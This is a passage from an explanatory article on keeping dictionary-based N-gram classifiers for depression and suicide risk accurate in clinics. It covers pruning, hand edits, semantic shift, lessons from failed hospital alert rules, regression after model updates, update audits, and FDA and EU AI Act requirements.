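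Pruning also works against the smaller category. Suppose that each million words of training text contains 150,000 words by depressed users and 850,000 by controls, and that the program prunes both categories at the same time. If depressed users write a phrase 60 times per million words, it occurs 9 times in their text and the program removes it from their category. If controls write it at a third of that rate, it occurs 17 times and stays in theirs. The model would then treat the phrase as a sign of "control", although depressed users write it three times as often.

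Burdisso and colleagues pruned to save memory and left the effect on accuracy to future work. A clinic's collection is much smaller, so memory is unlikely to be a problem, and the simplest solution is to turn pruning off. A service that needs pruning can exempt a list of phrases chosen by clinicians, starting with suicidal language.

### Keeping hand edits apart from the counts

If a therapist changes a weight directly, the next update will overwrite it, because the program computes all weights from the counts. A deleted entry will come back once new texts contain it often enough.

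Changing the counts instead is worse. To give a bigram a local value of 0.50 when the most frequent bigram has a count of 4,000, an editor would have to enter 872 invented occurrences. The value would still change, falling to 0.36 when the top count reached 8,000. Anyone who later used the counts to study how people write would also be including the invented occurrences.

Edits need a separate table that the program applies after computing the learned weights. Each row should contain the entry, the category, the change, the reason, the editor and the date. The learned weight stays visible next to the edited one, so a reviewer can see after each update whether the two have moved further apart. An edit that made sense with 30 training texts may be unnecessary with 3,000.

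The table has to distinguish between removing an entry and setting its weight to zero. If an editor removed "never mind" from Kolonin and Arinicheva's program, the program would score the "never" in that phrase on its own. An editor who wants the phrase to have no effect needs to keep the entry with a weight of zero, so that the program still matches the whole phrase and doesn't score its words separately.

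An update can change the relative effect of a protected edit even though the edited weight stays the same. Suppose a therapist fixes the weight of a phrase at 0.12 to match the learned weight of a similar phrase. If an update lowers all the learned bigram weights by 27%, the fixed weight will be 37% larger than the one it was meant to match. The reviewer should therefore recheck all fixed weights after a large update.

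### When words change their meaning

Counts measure how often people use a word, not what they mean by it. Harrigian and Dredze studied how this affects depression classifiers in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that "panic", "cuts" and "isolated" occurred in different contexts in 2020 than in 2019. The contexts of "panic" and "isolated" probably changed because people had begun to write about panic buying and about isolating to avoid infection.

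Harrigian and Dredze compared classifiers with different vocabularies, some of which left out words with unstable meanings. The classifiers had nearly the same F1 on the older labelled data, but on posts from the pandemic they gave different estimates of how much depression had changed. A held-out test set from the original period could not have shown which estimate to trust. This is a serious problem for any service that reports trends, because a rise in the use of "isolated" could be mistaken for a rise in depression.

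They also used a stability score that an auditor could copy. A program learns word embeddings separately from the texts of each period and lists the 100 words closest in meaning to "isolated" in each. If 30 words appear on both lists, the score is 0.30. A low score means someone should read recent examples before relying on the entry. The method needs many occurrences of a word, so it suits a large helpline better than a small practice, where a therapist could read 20 recent messages containing the word instead.

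Slower changes are easier to overlook. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) found that the meanings of "mental health" and "mental illness" had changed in two large collections of texts, in ways that suggest people increasingly treat both as problems or diseases. It did not test a classifier, but its use of a neutral control term would be useful in audits. Some change in a word's neighbors is normal, so an entry deserves attention when it has changed more than ordinary words have.

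Adding new texts corrects such shifts only slowly, because the old counts remain. Suppose "isolated" occurs in 200 old texts, half of them labelled as depressed, which gives it a UFN of 0.50. In each later year it occurs in 50 new texts, only 5 of them with that label. Its UFN is 0.42 after one year and 0.20 after twelve, although the new texts alone would give 0.10.

If the service halves the old counts before each yearly update, the weight drops below 0.20 after three years. But halving also causes pruning to remove more phrases, since a phrase with a count of 20 would drop to 10 and be removed. The service could instead rebuild the model from the last two years of texts, but it would lose evidence about rare phrases. Deciding how quickly to discount old texts requires judgment about the texts, and someone who works with the clients should have a say in it.

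### What happened to hospital alert rules

For decades, hospitals have maintained readable rules by hand for the alerts that their record systems show to clinicians. These rules are simpler than a dictionary with thousands of weights, but they still fail often.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them and the number of alerts declined only gradually. More than three years later, one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear. The researchers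 estimated that it had failed to appear 9,774 times, or 29% of the times it should have.

A dictionary could fail in the same way. If an app starts sending curly apostrophes instead of straight ones, every entry with "can't" or "don't" may stop matching, although each still looks correct on screen. Old messages would still match, so a test on last year's messages would not detect the problem.

In the second failure, an edit stopped an alert for lead tests in two-year-olds from working. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying any values, so the rule could never be true. It remained broken for 850 days, and the researchers estimate that about 177,000 alerts were missing, though one child could account for several. Staff had to document every change in a separate database, but it contained no entry for this one. There was also an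 automatic log, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the changes. The researchers found the cause by restoring old backup tapes.

The other two failures produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the system showed 1.24 million alerts when about 381,000 were expected, including one suggesting a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Then a fault in a drug database caused an alert to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking them. Users reported both problems almost at once, whereas the two failures that suppressed alerts lasted for years. In mental health, a failure to highlight suicidal language would be just as hard to notice, because the therapist would see no sign that anything was missing.

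Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, of whom 27 had experienced at least one such failure and about two-thirds had one at least every year. The sample was small and not representative. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns in other organizations and record systems, and code changes and software upgrades were again among the causes.

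The closest parallel to a dictionary is the value set, a list of codes that stands for a concept such as "drugs that help people stop smoking". *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures that involved how patients take a drug. In one, a list of stop-smoking drugs included varenicline pills. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came onto the market, the system automatically added it to the list. The reminder to offer smokers treatment then stopped appearing for those who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

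An incremental update can add entries with just as little supervision. The researchers' remedy was an automatic notice whenever a new form of a listed drug appears. The equivalent for a dictionary is a notice whenever an update adds a longer phrase that contains an existing entry. If "kill myself" is on the list and an update adds "kill myself laughing", someone should decide what the new phrase means before it takes effect.

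Clinicians' complaints helped reveal several of the nine failures. When an alert recommended blood tests for patients who only used eye drops, doctors dismissed it with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" A comment box beside each of a classifier's detections could collect the same kind of evidence with little effort, though only about false alarms.

An unchanged rule can start to give different results. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023. One alert, which warned that a patient did not have the right infection precautions, fired much more often in April. The technical team found no error and no change to the rule. The increase came around the time the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19.

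The same review covered an alert that warned nurses about patients' suicidal thoughts. Nurses took no action 138,720 of the 141,431 times it appeared, or 98%. An expert panel blamed its design, because it relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission, and suggested no response. An alert can therefore work as programmed for months without being of much use.

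### Correct results that become errors

An updated model can be more accurate overall and still misclassify texts that the old one classified correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test cases. Positive flips are cases that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right.

Suppose the old version classifies 700 of 1,000 labelled texts correctly and the new one 720. The new version may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 80 and introduced 60. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the 60 new errors, a negative flip rate of 6%, would surprise therapists who had learned which detections to trust.

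*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure called negative flip impact, which divides this rate by the new model's error rate. Here it is 6% divided by 28%, or 21%, so about a fifth of the new version's errors are on cases the old version got right. The measure helps in comparing updates to models with very different error rates.

Negative flips are common in language software. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in a range of text classification tasks, even after very slight changes to how the new model was trained. The study closest to an incremental update is *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), which examined text classifiers that receive new training data, as chatbots often do. Blending the weights of the old and new models reduced negative flips by up to a factor of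 three while keeping the gain in accuracy.

Blending the old and new versions would be easy in an N-gram classifier. With equal shares, a phrase whose weight fell from 0.12 to 0.09 would get 0.105. Blending would soften accidental changes, such as those from the intake forms, but it would also delay the correction of weights for words like "isolated". A separate test would be needed to show whether it reduces negative flips in a dictionary as much as in the published experiments.

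These measures depend on the labels being right, which is doubtful for cognitive distortions. A count of flips also gives every error the same weight, although missing one suicide plan that the old model detected can matter more than missing 50 overgeneralizations that it detected.

### An update audit

An audit should start with the list of entries that the update added, removed or reweighted. The list can be very long, so it has to be ranked. One way is to multiply the change in each entry's weight by the number of times the entry matches in recent messages. An invented example shows why this isn't enough:

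| Entry | Old weight | New weight | Matches in 10,000 messages | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 3,000 | +30.0 |
| "feel worthless" | 0.40 | 0.29 | 40 | −4.4 |
| "end it all" | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | −1.0 |

The ranking puts a tiny change to "I am" first and the loss of "end it all" last. A second list should therefore rank entries by change in weight alone, and a third should show a fixed set of critical phrases, whether or not they changed.

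If an update lowers the weight of every bigram by 27%, all of them will appear on the list of changed entries. The report should first give the typical change for each category and phrase length, then list the entries that differ from it. A large typical change is a warning sign, and the first thing to check is whether the new texts contain a form, a signature or other repeated wording.

Next, the researcher runs both versions on the same recent messages, as after a hand edit, and therapists read the texts whose classification changed. For SS3, the comparison should include after how many posts each version flags a person, because an update that still detects everyone but does so ten posts later may have done harm.

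The third check is a fixed set of test phrases. It resembles the content-validity test sets that clinicians use before a model goes into service, but it checks that the update has lost nothing important. The set should include the phrases behind earlier edits and sentences that the model must not flag. Wright and colleagues note that the hospital had no routine test of rules that staff had not meant to change, and such a test might have caught the broken lead alert within a day. The amiodarone case shows the limit of this method, because a test patient with the old drug code would have passed. Someone therefore has to keep adding sentences written the way clients now write, with current slang, emojis and punctuation.

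The fourth part is a recent labelled sample of the clinic's own messages. The service must keep this sample out of incremental training, which is easy to get wrong when every newly labelled text goes straight into the model. The sample should also include messages that the model did not flag. If therapists label only flagged messages and the service trains on those, the training data leaves out the cases the model misses, and each update raises the model's confidence in phrases already in the model.

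Some failures happen between updates, so the service should also track the number of detections per week. Wright and colleagues predicted the number of alerts from the date and whether it was a weekday, then compared the prediction with the actual number. Al Wahsh and colleagues used a simpler rule, looking for points after which an alert's frequency at least doubled or halved. Either method would work for a category with hundreds of detections a week.

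If an entry normally matches four times a week and matches occur at random, the probability of a week with no matches is about 2%, so such a week suggests that the entry may have stopped working. An entry that normally matches once a month would have to go about four months without a match to reach the same probability. For entries this rare, test phrases are the only quick way to find out whether they still work.

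All this takes staff time. An expert panel in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018) agreed on 47 recommendations for hospital alerts but acknowledged that not every organization has the people and money to follow them all. A small practice could reasonably update its model once a year instead of every week, with one proper audit after the update. It should keep the old version ready, because restoring it is the fastest response to a failed update.

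### What regulators require

In the United States, the main document on planned changes is the Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A manufacturer can use a change control plan to describe future updates when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

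According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally binding. An earlier version of the guidance had widened the scope from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general, which Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considers the most noteworthy change in that version.

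For an N-gram classifier, such a plan might allow yearly updates with texts from the same kind of clinic, provided that the new version detects every phrase on a critical list and loses no more than two percentage points of recall on a recent sample. Edits by clinicians are harder to plan for, because a manufacturer can specify the conditions for deleting entries but can't describe in advance every change a therapist may decide to make.

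The plan matters only if the classifier is a medical device. A tool that researchers use to compare groups of Reddit users is not one. US law also exempts some software that supports health professionals. One condition is that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which a readable dictionary helps them do. Software that gives its results directly to patients does not qualify. A company that wants to sell a suicide-risk tool should settle with the FDA whether the tool is a medical device before planning any updates.

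The rules are still developing. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on monitoring after sale, among other topics. The paper would concern a dictionary only indirectly, even one drafted by a language model, because the finished classifier does not generate anything. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Medmarc, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has posted its own guidance on change control plans for software, which aims to make national rules more alike.

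The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime, and the people overseeing them must be able to understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Organizations that use such a system must assign this oversight to trained staff and keep the logs for at least six months. The act also has a counterpart to the American plans. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in its original assessment do not count as substantial.

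A classifier sold to support diagnosis or treatment would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because European law requires an outside body to assess most medical software of this kind. The act's high-risk duties for AI in such devices were set to start in August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year, so they do not yet apply in December 2026. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list, for which the act originally set August 2026 and the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest, so a crisis service should first check which date applies to it. A dictionary written entirely by hand may fall outside the act, since its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems based solely on rules that people wrote. A dictionary whose weights were learned by an algorithm is much more likely to be covered.

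Neither system was designed for a clinic that builds and edits its own model. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for the US Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. Gottlieb argues that such models should be regulated, but not like commercial devices. The proposal may not help a private practice where three therapists use a dictionary-based model on a laptop.
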